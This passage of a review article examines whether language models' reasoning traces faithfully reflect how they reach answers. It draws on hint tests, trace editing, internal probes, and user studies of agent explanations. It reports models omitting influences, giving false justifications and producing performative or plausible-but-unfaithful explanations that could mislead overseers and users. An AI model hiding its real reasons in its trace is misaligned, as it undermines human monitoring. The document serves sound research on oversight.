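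The 55.4% figure doesn't measure how often models do this. In the models with the most omissions, most of the answers Young examined were a bare letter, because the prompt had told the models to select exactly one option. Such an answer omits the hint along with all the other reasoning. The trace is also far longer than the answer, typically thousands of tokens, so it has more chances to contain a listed word. Some of those words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can appear for unrelated reasons, and a model that merely repeats the prompt at the start of its trace can count as having acknowledged the hint. Output limits also cut off some responses before the answer was complete, though Young estimates that this changes the overall figure by at most about 3 points.

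To show that models conceal influences, one would want to know how many of the answers that give reasons leave out the hint. Young read just over 60 cases closely, which is enough to show that false justifications occur but not how common they are. In one trace, GPT-OSS-120B planned not to state that an option was false "to avoid confusion". Young treats this as direct evidence that the model plans what to conceal. The trace does show a plan to leave something out, but the stated reason is clarity, and one sentence can't settle whether that was the real reason.

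Young favors the hypothesis that training which rewards correct answers teaches models to use any helpful information in the trace and to present a clean result. This training would not reward a model for including its reasons in the answer.

Whatever the cause, these results give a practical reason to prefer the raw trace to the visible answer when checking for an influence such as a leaked key. They don't show that the trace is a complete or accurate account of the model's computation. The same model wrote both the trace and the answer, and a difference between them doesn't show which one is right.

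### Hints that need no reasoning

Many hints in these tests state the answer. A model can use "a professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything down, so the tests may be detecting the omission of a trivial step. A reader raised this objection to the Anthropic study in a comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* on the forum LessWrong. The reader hoped traces would be more informative in harder cases, such as a model planning to deceive its developers, where it would have to write out its reasoning to succeed.

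METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which stated the answer while others had to be worked out. One was a programmer's note that gave the expected answer as the length of a certain Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how well each model could decode each clue when it had to answer immediately. The three clues copied from Anthropic's earlier evaluation were trivial for every model, but the models had almost no chance of decoding the hardest clues without writing a trace.

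METR paired these clues with difficult mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that would be very hard to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Across 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had decoded it. In those three, the model may have solved the original problem without using the clue.

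METR had changed the format because it found a flaw in Anthropic's. The original evaluation counted a model as having used the clue if it got a question wrong without the clue and right with it. But METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without clues, and of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. When a model improves by luck, its trace has no influence from the clue to mention, so counting these cases makes traces look less faithful than they are. Anthropic's later work adjusts for random guessing, but METR notes that the adjustment may be too small when a model has already ruled out some options. This problem should affect Young's results less, because a model that switched answers by chance would have to pick one particular wrong option to be counted.

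METR's result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a trace is faithful if it either mentions the clue or contains every major step of the reasoning. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR counts this trace as faithful because it contains all the arithmetic, even though it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

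The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. METR's study provides strong evidence that when a model needs to write out steps, they appear in the trace, but it doesn't show that the model will say why it is taking them. The steps may be enough for an overseer looking for signs of cheating, and METR's automatic detector identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue. But the dream would badly mislead a user who wants to know the reason for a decision.

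METR also lists limitations of its study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR had to use a prompt that pushed models to rely on them. This may have made models mention the clues more often. METR expects traces to be much less reliable for simple behaviour, such as taking an applicant's protected characteristics into account when reviewing a CV. Many routine decisions by software agents are this simple. For example, deciding whether to send an expense claim to a manager takes one comparison with a spending limit. A model could make that comparison, or be influenced by the employee's name, without writing any reasoning.

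### Editing the trace

Hint tests change the prompt and leave the trace as the model wrote it. Lanham and colleagues instead edited the trace to find out whether the model's answer depended on it. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and had been through training as an assistant, but it predated today's reasoning models, and its traces averaged only four sentences. They tried four edits on eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

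- They cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole trace with a row of dots.
- They had another model reword the beginning of the trace, then let the original model finish it.

In an example of the second edit, the model must work out what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. The researchers then change 24% to 20% in the trace. The model continues from the false figure, gets 6%, finds that this isn't among the options, and picks 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written step.

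The results varied widely between tasks. The table's scores for cutting and for mistakes summarise how often each edit changed the answer when made at different positions in the trace. A score of 0 means the edit never changed the answer.

| Task | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
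| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| School science, easier set (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Having a trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. On the logic questions, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

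Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace. This is evidence that the model wasn't using the extra tokens for helpful calculations unrelated to their content. Rewording the trace made little difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that the model stored useful information in its choice of words. Both findings come from one older model with very short traces, so they can't rule out hidden information in the wording of models that have since had much more training on traces of thousands of tokens.

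Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models depended on the trace less as they got larger and more as the sums got harder. They conclude that a smaller model may be the better choice when faithful reasoning matters.

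This conclusion needs care because the measure is closely tied to accuracy. A model that can answer correctly without a trace is unlikely to change its answer after writing one. Across the eight tasks, the better the large model did without a trace, the less the trace affected its answers, almost without exception. A low score may therefore show only that the question was easy for the model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises this possibility in its title and examines whether the effect of size holds beyond the one family of models that Lanham and colleagues tested. As the example of Australia's capital showed, a trace can be accurate even if overwriting it does not change the answer.

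Lanham and colleagues say that each of their tests can rule out one way for a trace to be unfaithful, but that passing a test doesn't prove a trace faithful, because they had no independent knowledge of the model's reasoning.

Researchers can also combine an edit with a hint test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* takes traces that never mention a hint, replaces each trace with three dots, and asks the model again with the hint still in the prompt. If the answer stays the same, the model may have taken it straight from the hint. If the answer changes, the written steps were contributing to it even though they never mentioned the hint.

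A newer approach examines the links between steps. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first work out which earlier steps each step needs as logical support. They then use the model's own probabilities to estimate how much each step depends on the earlier text, and split this total, $D$, into two parts:

$$D = D_1 + D_2$$

Here $D_2$ is the dependence on steps that provide logical support and $D_1$ is any further dependence on the earlier text, so $D_1/D$ measures unfaithfulness. Suppose the third step of a proof follows from the first alone, but the model becomes much less likely to write it if the second step is missing. Then the second step affects the third in a way that isn't part of the proof's logic.

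On mathematical and multi-step reasoning problems, Liu and colleagues found that the model tended to be less certain of answers with less faithful traces. But unfaithfulness was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, so a reader can't infer from a correct answer that the steps above it produced it. The method's standard for what should matter is also strict, since an earlier step can legitimately influence the order or wording of a later one without being a premise for it.

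### Tests inside the model

Deleting a fact from a trace doesn't remove it from the model's parameters, so the model can still use it. Tutek and colleagues (2025) and Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore alter the parameters. According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), both groups make the model unlearn the knowledge used in a step and then check whether its answer changes. A changed answer is evidence that the model relied on that knowledge. But the unlearning could also damage related knowledge or leave some of the target knowledge intact, which would make the inference less reliable.

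Other researchers read the model's internal activity while it writes, without altering the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activity partway through the trace. They also forced the model to answer early, and used a separate monitor to predict the final answer from the trace so far.

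On easy MMLU questions that mostly required recall, the probes identified the final answer far earlier than the monitor did. The model had in effect settled on an answer but kept writing as if it had not, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. On difficult GPQA Diamond questions that required several steps, they found signs of genuine reasoning. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU but only up to 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

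This fits with the other designs' results. Lanham and colleagues' model hardly used its trace on easy science questions but relied on it for algebra, and METR found missing steps almost only where models could decode the clue at once. Because the studies used different models and methods, their agreement is better evidence than any single study that traces become more informative when the task requires them.

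"Performative" here means that the model wrote the text after settling on an answer, not that it was performing for an audience. Such text may still be accurate, but a reader who takes it for live deliberation will overestimate how carefully the model weighed the alternatives. However, Boppana and colleagues found that moments of backtracking or sudden insight occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the answer the model favoured, so a "Wait" in a trace may be worth a reader's attention.

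A probe shows that information is present in the model and leaves open whether the model uses it. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to test use. They relied on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a list of features, which researchers treat as concepts. They ran each question with and without the model's trace and identified the concepts that were active in both runs at the point of answering. They then removed these shared concepts from the run without the trace and measured the fall in the probability of the answer:

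$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer after removal})$$

If the probability of an answer falls from 0.8 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ is 0.5. Removing the shared concepts had a much larger effect than removing the same number of other active concepts at random, but the size of this effect was only weakly related to how much the two runs overlapped. In a case study, some of the concepts that mattered did not appear in the written trace. So a person may not be able to find the concepts behind a decision in the text, even when the trace involves them.

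These experiments covered five models with at most 9 billion parameters, and used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a trace. Two runs that end in the same answer probably share features that represent the answer itself. Removing those features would lower the answer's probability even if the two runs had reached it through different reasoning, so a large $\Delta p$ is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it first appears.

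Researchers have also used a model's internal activity to flag individual traces as unfaithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on how a model's activity changes through its layers and over the course of a trace. They tested it on five datasets with existing labels, using balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. With the language model Qwen3, the classifier averaged 0.749. A language model that judged the visible reasoning scored between 0.444 and 0.673, depending on the dataset, so on some datasets it did little or no better than guessing. The classifier learns from the labels, so it reproduces any errors in them. METR notes of its own experiments that the situations where researchers can easily establish a model's true reasoning are those where they least need to read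 the trace.

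## Ratings of terse control traces and fuller explanations

Belcamino and colleagues showed people text from JANUS, the robot architecture whose inner speech ends in one of four signals, and asked how helpful it was. The experiments described so far test traces without readers. JANUS suits a study with readers because one module writes a short control trace and another writes a fuller explanation for the user.

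### How JANUS answers a question

JANUS can work in several domains, and its main test case is dietary advice. Belcamino and colleagues illustrate it with a user who asks how many carbohydrates are in tiramisu:

1. Scope detection decides which domain the request belongs to, such as diet, films or travel.
2. Intent recognition turns the sentence into a structured task, here a request for information about a dish, and fills in the task's one required field, the name of the dish.
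3. A memory module supplies anything relevant from earlier conversations.
4. Inner speech checks that every required field has a value. It outputs "proceed" and notes that the answer needs outside evidence.
5. Query generation writes a database query, and the software runs it on a database of dishes, ingredients and allergens.
6. Outer speech writes a reply from the result.

The rule for the fourth step is

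$$c = \text{PROCEED} \Rightarrow \text{COMP}(\tau, \theta) = 1$$

where $c$ is the signal, $\tau$ is the task, $\theta$ is the set of values found in the request, and COMP equals 1 only if every required field has a valid value. The rule works in one direction, so JANUS can still reject a complete request or switch it to another domain. Creating a user profile requires five fields: an identifier and daily targets for calories, protein, carbohydrate and fat. If the user leaves out the fat target, inner speech should output "clarify", and JANUS asks for the number instead of assuming one.

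Users normally see only the reply, whereas some other robots speak their inner speech aloud.

### What raters thought of the text

Belcamino and colleagues sampled 30 text fragments each from the scope detection, inner speech and outer speech modules. They divided the 90 fragments among three forms, each with ten from every module, and six people completed each form. The raters saw the user's request, the fragment, and the information the module had used, which was the task and its fields for inner speech and the database query and any results for outer speech. They scored each fragment from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance to the context, and usefulness for understanding the system's behaviour.

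| Module | Clarity | Relevance | Usefulness for understanding behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer speech | 4.53 | 4.44 | 4.37 |
| Inner speech | 3.89 | 3.91 | 3.61 |
| Scope detection | 3.91 | 3.98 | 3.63 |

Outer speech scored higher than inner speech on every question. Its lead in usefulness, 0.76 points, is larger than the standard deviation of either module's scores (0.52 and 0.61), so the choice of fragments probably doesn't explain it. Inner speech still scored above the midpoint of 3, so raters found this control text somewhat helpful even though the module didn't write it for them.

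These ratings don't show that people understand a robot better when it explains itself at greater length, because the modules differ in much more than length, and Belcamino and colleagues don't report how long the fragments were. Inner speech explains why JANUS was ready to look something up, while outer speech explains the answer, and raters may care more about the answer. The context raters saw also differed. A rater who can already see that the dish field contains "tiramisu" learns little from a fragment that reports this, but learns a good deal from a sentence that puts a database query and its result into plain English.

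The raters also didn't have to use the text, for example to predict what JANUS would do next or to find a mistake. A fragment can get low ratings and still be very useful for these tasks. In the earlier booking assistant example, "CLARIFY: date" let an engineer predict every case, but a lay reader would probably have rated it poorly.

### Whether the control trace drives the decision

In a separate test, Belcamino and colleagues gave the inner speech module 40 requests with their structured tasks, and it decided correctly every time whether JANUS had enough information to go ahead. With only 40 requests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers also tested each module in isolation, on inputs they had prepared. In use, however, intent recognition might extract the wrong dish, and the inner speech module would then let the request through because the field was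 filled.

Inner speech produces both a signal and a short rationale for it. The signal affects what JANUS does by design, because the rest of the software acts on it. With ordinary chains of thought, researchers need experiments to find out whether the text has any effect, so a control trace has an advantage here. But the test doesn't show whether the rationale affects the signal. One line of ordinary code could check for an empty field, and a language model could well do it without using the rationale it writes. If the module writes the signal first, the rationale is a post-hoc explanation. If it writes the rationale first, researchers could edit the rationale to state that a field is missing and see whether "proceed" becomes "clarify".

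The "faithfulness constraint" in JANUS concerns groundedness, so it doesn't fill this gap. It requires the carbohydrate figure in the reply to come from the evidence, but JANUS could satisfy it and still give a false account of why it went ahead with the request.

### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often ask language models to score text instead. Belcamino and colleagues gave the same questions to seven models using G-Eval, a method in which a model scores text against written criteria. The table shows how far the models' average score exceeded the human average. The figure in brackets is the average size of the error per fragment, in either direction.

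| Module | Clarity | Relevance | Usefulness for understanding behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer speech | +0.30 (0.39) | +0.43 (0.49) | +0.13 (0.39) |
| Inner speech | +0.53 (0.59) | +0.34 (0.85) | +0.18 (0.61) |
| Scope detection | +0.74 (0.82) | +0.81 (0.88) | +0.47 (0.65) |

The models overrated every module on every question. Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse as text becomes more schematic, and recommend using such judges mainly for quick checks on text meant for users. The scores for scope detection clearly support that conclusion. The scores for inner speech support it less clearly, because on relevance the models overrated inner speech by less than outer speech. However, their average error on single fragments was much larger for inner speech (0.85 against 0.49), so they must have scored some fragments far too low and others far too high.

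People rated outer speech 0.62 points clearer than scope detection, but the models' ratings differed by only 0.18. A developer who relied only on the models' ratings when deciding whether to show control text to users might wrongly conclude that the routing text was nearly as readable as the explanation.

The models also ranked the fragments only roughly as people did. Across all 90, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.46 for usefulness, 0.36 for clarity and 0.27 for relevance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even these figures may overstate the agreement, because a judge that scored all outer speech above everything else would achieve some correlation without being able to tell a good control trace from a bad one. One of the judges, Llama Scout, also appears to have written the fragments. Language models can favour their own text, which might have raised the scores a little,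 but this wouldn't explain why the error was largest for scope detection.

### Two styles of explanation for the same move

The JANUS raters never compared two explanations of one decision. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *Automated Rationale Generation*, using Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs. They collected over 2,000 explained moves from 60 people, who played the game and explained each move aloud while it paused. They then trained a neural network to turn a position and a move into an explanation of the kind a player would give.

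The focused-view version of the network received only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog, while the complete-view version received the whole board. Ehsan and colleagues expected the focused view to produce concise, local reasons and the complete view to produce detailed, longer-term ones. The table paraphrases the four example pairs they print and gives the number of words in each original.

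| Move | Focused view | Words | Complete view | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | To avoid cars to the left and in front | 22 | To be more central, with more time to react to cars from either side | 22 |
| Up | The path ahead was clear | 17 | The truck wasn't going to hit the frog | 18 |
| Left | To jump onto the next log | 13 | Other logs looked likely to arrive too late, and the frog will jump if its log drifts too far right | 37 |
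| Down | To avoid falling off | 12 | The middle log wasn't going to arrive in time, and the logs have to line up for the next jumps | 34 |

Two of the four pairs hardly differ in length. In the first pair, the versions give different reasons for the same move. In one, the frog is escaping from cars, and in the other, it is choosing a better position in case cars come. Someone who prefers the second version may prefer its reason rather than its amount of detail.

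In a preference study, 65 people watched videos of the moves with both styles of explanation. They then said which style gave them more confidence in the agent and which they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
| After a mistake | 17 | 46 |
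| After unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 |

People who chose the complete view often said it showed planning and awareness of the surroundings. Others found the focused view easier to follow, and some thought taking one step at a time would make it easier to see what had gone wrong. Nobody had to diagnose a real mistake, so these are opinions about a hypothetical robot.

Ehsan and colleagues had also run a rating study with 128 other people, split into two groups. Each group saw one of the two styles next to a good explanation by a human player and a random explanation. The complete view got higher ratings than the focused view. But the human explanations, which were the same for both groups, got lower ratings when they appeared next to the complete view. Participants were apparently rating each explanation relative to the others on the screen. This could also have happened with JANUS, where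 every form mixed control text with polished explanations. The control text might have scored better by itself. When Ehsan's participants explained their ratings, many said that an explanation's fit to the situation, not its length, helped them understand a move.

None of these results bear on faithfulness. Ehsan and colleagues designed the network to explain an action "as if a human had performed the behavior", and they say its output needn't reveal how the agent decides. The moves in their user studies came from human players, so there was no software decision to explain. Yet one participant wanted the complete view after a failure to help fix the problem in the robot's reasoning. The text contained no record of such reasoning, so a repair based on it could easily have changed the wrong thing. The extra detail made people more confident in the agent without showing them how it chose its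 moves, which is the danger Jacovi and Goldberg saw in explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

### Lists of rules and written explanations

In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared explanations in a simulated search-and-rescue task. An engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims across a grid of 20 rooms. To explain an action, the researchers first train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent. They then follow the tree's branches for the current situation and record the answer to each question. Either a template turns this list into simple statements, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble", or a language model writes an explanation from it.

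Forty participants gave 1,106 responses. For each response, they saw an action, what happened afterwards and two explanations, and said which explanation was more helpful or that both were equally helpful. They significantly preferred the language model's explanations to the template's, and didn't prefer a human expert's explanations to the language model's. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports the same findings from an earlier version of the study with 32 participants.

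The template's output can be longer than the explanation participants preferred. One decision path printed in *Understanding Your Agent* has 32 lines, nearly all about where the agents are not and which rooms have no rubble. An expert explained it in two sentences, picking out the one line that matters, which reports rubble in a nearby room, and inferring that the engineer is going there to clear it. In the earlier version of the study, the language model and the human expert tended to mention the same features of a situation, while the template often mentioned less helpful ones, such as "not in room". So participants seem to have wanted the relevant facts and a purpose rather than more text.

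The purpose is an inference, though, and often wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on agents whose strategies they knew. One type of agent explored every room before rescuing anyone. When such an agent was heading for a distant room, the explanations identified its strategy in 90% of 20 cases but its destination in only 25%. The template can't make this mistake because it never names a destination. It describes the tree accurately, but the tree only imitates the agent. The tree chose the same action as the agent between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the strategy and the role, and two systems can choose the same action for different reasons.

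For a third kind of explanation, the language model saw a sample of the agent's past moves instead of the rules. Half of these explanations contained something false, but participants liked those no less than the accurate ones.

Another option is to start with a short explanation and let readers ask for more. In a small follow-up, ten participants could question the language model about its explanations. They asked for clarification, asked what would happen if the situation were different, and sometimes asked for a shorter answer. They found this helpful when the agent unexpectedly explored first, but not when it rescued people straight away. The model still had only the list of rules to base its answers on. When a user in the earlier version asked why the medic had ignored a victim, the model made a reasonable guess that the medic either hadn't observed the victim or hadn't taken the victim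 into account.

### Preferred explanations and useful ones

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, returned to the search-and-rescue task and added a test of prediction. Twenty-nine participants, mostly students, predicted an agent's next action without an explanation and then again with one. They did better with the language model's explanations than with the template's, with an odds ratio of 4.0. If readers of the template were right half the time, for example, this would mean that readers of the language model's explanation were right 80% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 18.1 for this comparison, while its detailed results give 4.0. The difference is significant either way.)

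The same participants also said which explanations they found more helpful, so we can check whether people prefer the explanations that help them predict.

| Language model's explanation from rules, compared with | Which participants preferred | Which led to better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Language model from rules | Language model from rules |
| Language model's explanation from sample moves | No significant difference | Language model from rules |
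| Human expert's explanation | Human expert | No significant difference |

Preference and prediction agree in only one of the three comparisons. The most worrying result is in the second row, where participants found explanations from sample moves about as helpful as explanations from rules but predicted far worse with the sample moves (odds ratio of at least 14). In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation from sample moves didn't match the agent's strategy, but they liked it as much or more because it could have been right for another agent. The JANUS ratings are of the same kind as the ratings that failed to track prediction here, so they are weak evidence about whether outer speech would help anyone predict the robot.

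Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements, and found no significant relation between the marked statements and the real errors. They conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors, but their estimate is too imprecise to establish this. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 10, so people might be quite good at detecting errors or no good at all. Relying on readers to catch the mistakes would still be unwise.

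None of these comparisons changes length alone. Researchers could do so by writing up a single JANUS decision in two ways with the same facts, such as "Dish name present. Proceed." and "You've told me which dish you mean, and that's all I need to look it up, so I'm going ahead." Separate groups would each read one version, rate it, and predict what JANUS does with new requests, some of which lack a required field. If both groups predicted equally well but the longer version got higher ratings, the extra words would have made the text more pleasant to read but no more useful for prediction.

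## Ratings of long model traces, summaries and rewritten explanations

The JANUS raters gave short control text lower scores than text written for users. Two papers on reasoning traces report nearly the opposite pattern, with people scoring the longest texts lowest and two-sentence traces highest. Bhambri and colleagues first reported these ratings in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), published at the computational linguistics conference ACL, includes the same ratings and adds more training experiments. Both papers ask whether the traces that are best for training a model are also the easiest for people to understand.

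### Four versions of the same reasoning

The questions come from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. Each includes a list of dated facts about a person, some of them absurd. In one question, the politician Gilbert Collard joins the European Parliament in July 2019, and the model must name another position he held then. The expected answer is general secretary of the National Rally, a French party.

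Bhambri and colleagues prepared four kinds of trace for such questions. The first three are DeepSeek R1's raw traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them, and GPT-4o-mini's post-hoc explanations of them. All three come from questions that R1 answered correctly. An algorithm built the fourth kind, which the researchers call correct traces, from the dataset's labels. These traces state how the two events relate in time and copy the relevant fact from the list.

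| Kind of trace | Approximate words | Reasoning in the Collard example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | 320 | Party membership and the post of general secretary both fit, but the question asks for one position, and the post is a leadership role |
| Post-hoc explanation | 200 | Party membership doesn't count because it isn't a formal position |
| Summary | 80 | Both fit, but the post is the most relevant |
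| Correct trace | 40 | The relation is "during", and the relevant fact is that he held the post from 2018 to 2022 |

The researchers then fine-tuned four small models on each kind of trace, so that they learned to write such a trace before answering. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training on raw R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and training on the correct traces generally gave the lowest.

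### What people thought of them

Separate groups of 25 people, recruited online, each rated one kind of trace. Everyone saw the same five questions, with the facts, the model's answer and the trace, and rated statements about the trace from 1 to 5. At the end they rated how demanding the task was.

| Statement or question | Raw R1 | Explanation | Summary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.27 | 4.55 | 4.56 |
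| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.29 | 4.45 | 4.82 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.29 | 4.53 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.26 | 4.54 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.29 | 4.24 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.92 | 2.87 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.17 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.42 | 2.04 | 2.42 |

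Readers rated raw traces worst on every measure. They rated the correct traces best on the statements about reasoning, except that these tied with summaries on whether people understood the reasoning. Readers also reported that the correct traces took more effort than summaries or explanations.

The third line of the table is the most revealing. The instructions described each trace as a step-by-step explanation of how the model had arrived at its answer, but the algorithm had built the correct traces from labels, without using any model's reasoning. (A heading in the ACL paper's appendix suggests that fine-tuned models wrote the examples, but the main text attributes the correct traces to the algorithm.) If the main text is right, people gave their highest score for understanding the model to text that was unrelated to how a model reached its answer, and so was plausible but not faithful,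 as Jacovi and Goldberg define those terms.

The high score for anticipating the next steps may be partly due to the format. Every correct trace is the same two sentences with different details, so anyone who has read one can guess how the next will go. They still may not be able to predict the model's answer to a new question.

Ratings on the two "faithfulness" statements, about gaps and consistency with the facts, can't reveal whether an explanation misreports the original reasoning, because readers of the explanations never saw R1's traces. In the Collard example, R1's trace interprets "position" in the question as covering both party membership and the post, but the explanation uses the same word to rule membership out. Another question asks what Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau did while he was a member of Canada's House of Commons. R1's trace gives two answers, Premier of Quebec and Speaker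 of the Senate, and the correct trace cites the facts for both. The explanation accepts only the first, on the grounds that nobody can sit in both chambers at once.

The test used only questions that R1 had answered correctly, which also favored polished text. A long, hesitant trace might be more useful when the answer is wrong, because it can include the right option and show where the model dropped it.

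### How reliable the numbers are

The scores are probably means, although both papers call them medians. The median of 25 whole-number ratings is a whole number, so a mental demand of 4.65 can't be a median. It can't be the mean of exactly 25 such ratings either, since the nearest possible values are 4.64 and 4.68, so at least some groups must have had a different number of members. The 2025 paper also reports 100 participants in some places and 125, in five groups, in another. A fifth group might have rated deliberately incorrect traces, which would have been a valuable comparison, but neither paper reports such ratings.

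The 2025 paper compares the groups with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The difference in frustration between raw and correct traces has a p-value of 0.013. This is significant if the correction covers only the three workload questions (a threshold of 0.017), but not if it covers all seven measures (0.007) or all 21 tests in the paper (0.002). The p-value may be wrong, because the paper gives two different test statistics for this comparison, and with groups of 25 either would imply a smaller p-value. The ACL paper repeats the claim of significance without reporting any p-values.

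The results for mental demand are also odd. Raw traces scored 1.73 points higher than explanations on a five-point scale, yet the 2025 paper reports no significant difference (p = 0.21). If the scores are means from groups of about 25, a gap that large should be significant. The ACL paper nevertheless concludes that raw traces imposed a higher load than every other kind, so the workload results should be checked against the original data. The other ratings seem more reliable, because raw traces differ from each of the other kinds with p-values below 0.001, which remain significant under even the strictest correction. However, the study used only five questions, so the scores may partly reflect those particular texts.

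### Training on incorrect traces

Bhambri and colleagues conclude more broadly that a trace can help a model without being correct or meaningful to people. To test this, they trained models on traces with the wrong time relation and the wrong fact, always followed by the right answer. They did the same with two other datasets, MARCO, which has real Bing search queries, and bAbI, which has simple reasoning exercises. The table shows the percentage of final answers each model got right after training.

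| Dataset and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

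Models did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones in three of the seven rows and worse in four. So Bhambri and colleagues are right that incorrect traces don't always reduce accuracy, but the table doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant. In five rows, models did better with no trace than with correct traces. These tasks mostly don't need the kind of trace the researchers supplied, so they are a weak test of whether a useful trace has to be meaningful.

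The researchers suggest that the models learned the form of the traces and ignored their meaning. Ignoring the meaning makes sense when the traces are always wrong, but models trained on good traces may not do the same. A statistical test in the ACL paper found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers, but it has the same problem, because the researchers ran it only on models trained on incorrect traces. They also treat the result as proof that the two are independent, but the test only failed to detect a link.

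On CoTemp QA, the two smaller models trained on wrong facts still picked out the right fact for 57% and 74% of the test questions, so their traces may have been more informative than the ones they learned from.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, ran a cleaner experiment. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising known cell. Each step has an exact meaning, so a program can check a trace line by line, which isn't possible with R1's English traces.

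Some models learned from mazes, each paired with its correct path and its own trace. Others learned from the same mazes and paths, but with each trace taken from a different maze. The table shows how often models trained on one type of maze found a valid path.

| Test mazes | Trained without traces | Trained on matching traces | Trained on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
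| Similar type | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Mazes with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

Learning to write a trace helped enormously, even when the training traces described other mazes. No trace from a model trained on swapped traces was a valid search of the maze in question, so the benefit can't have come from carrying out A* correctly. Valmeekam and colleagues propose that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt. In simplified notation, the model benefits from any added text $A$ for which

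$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

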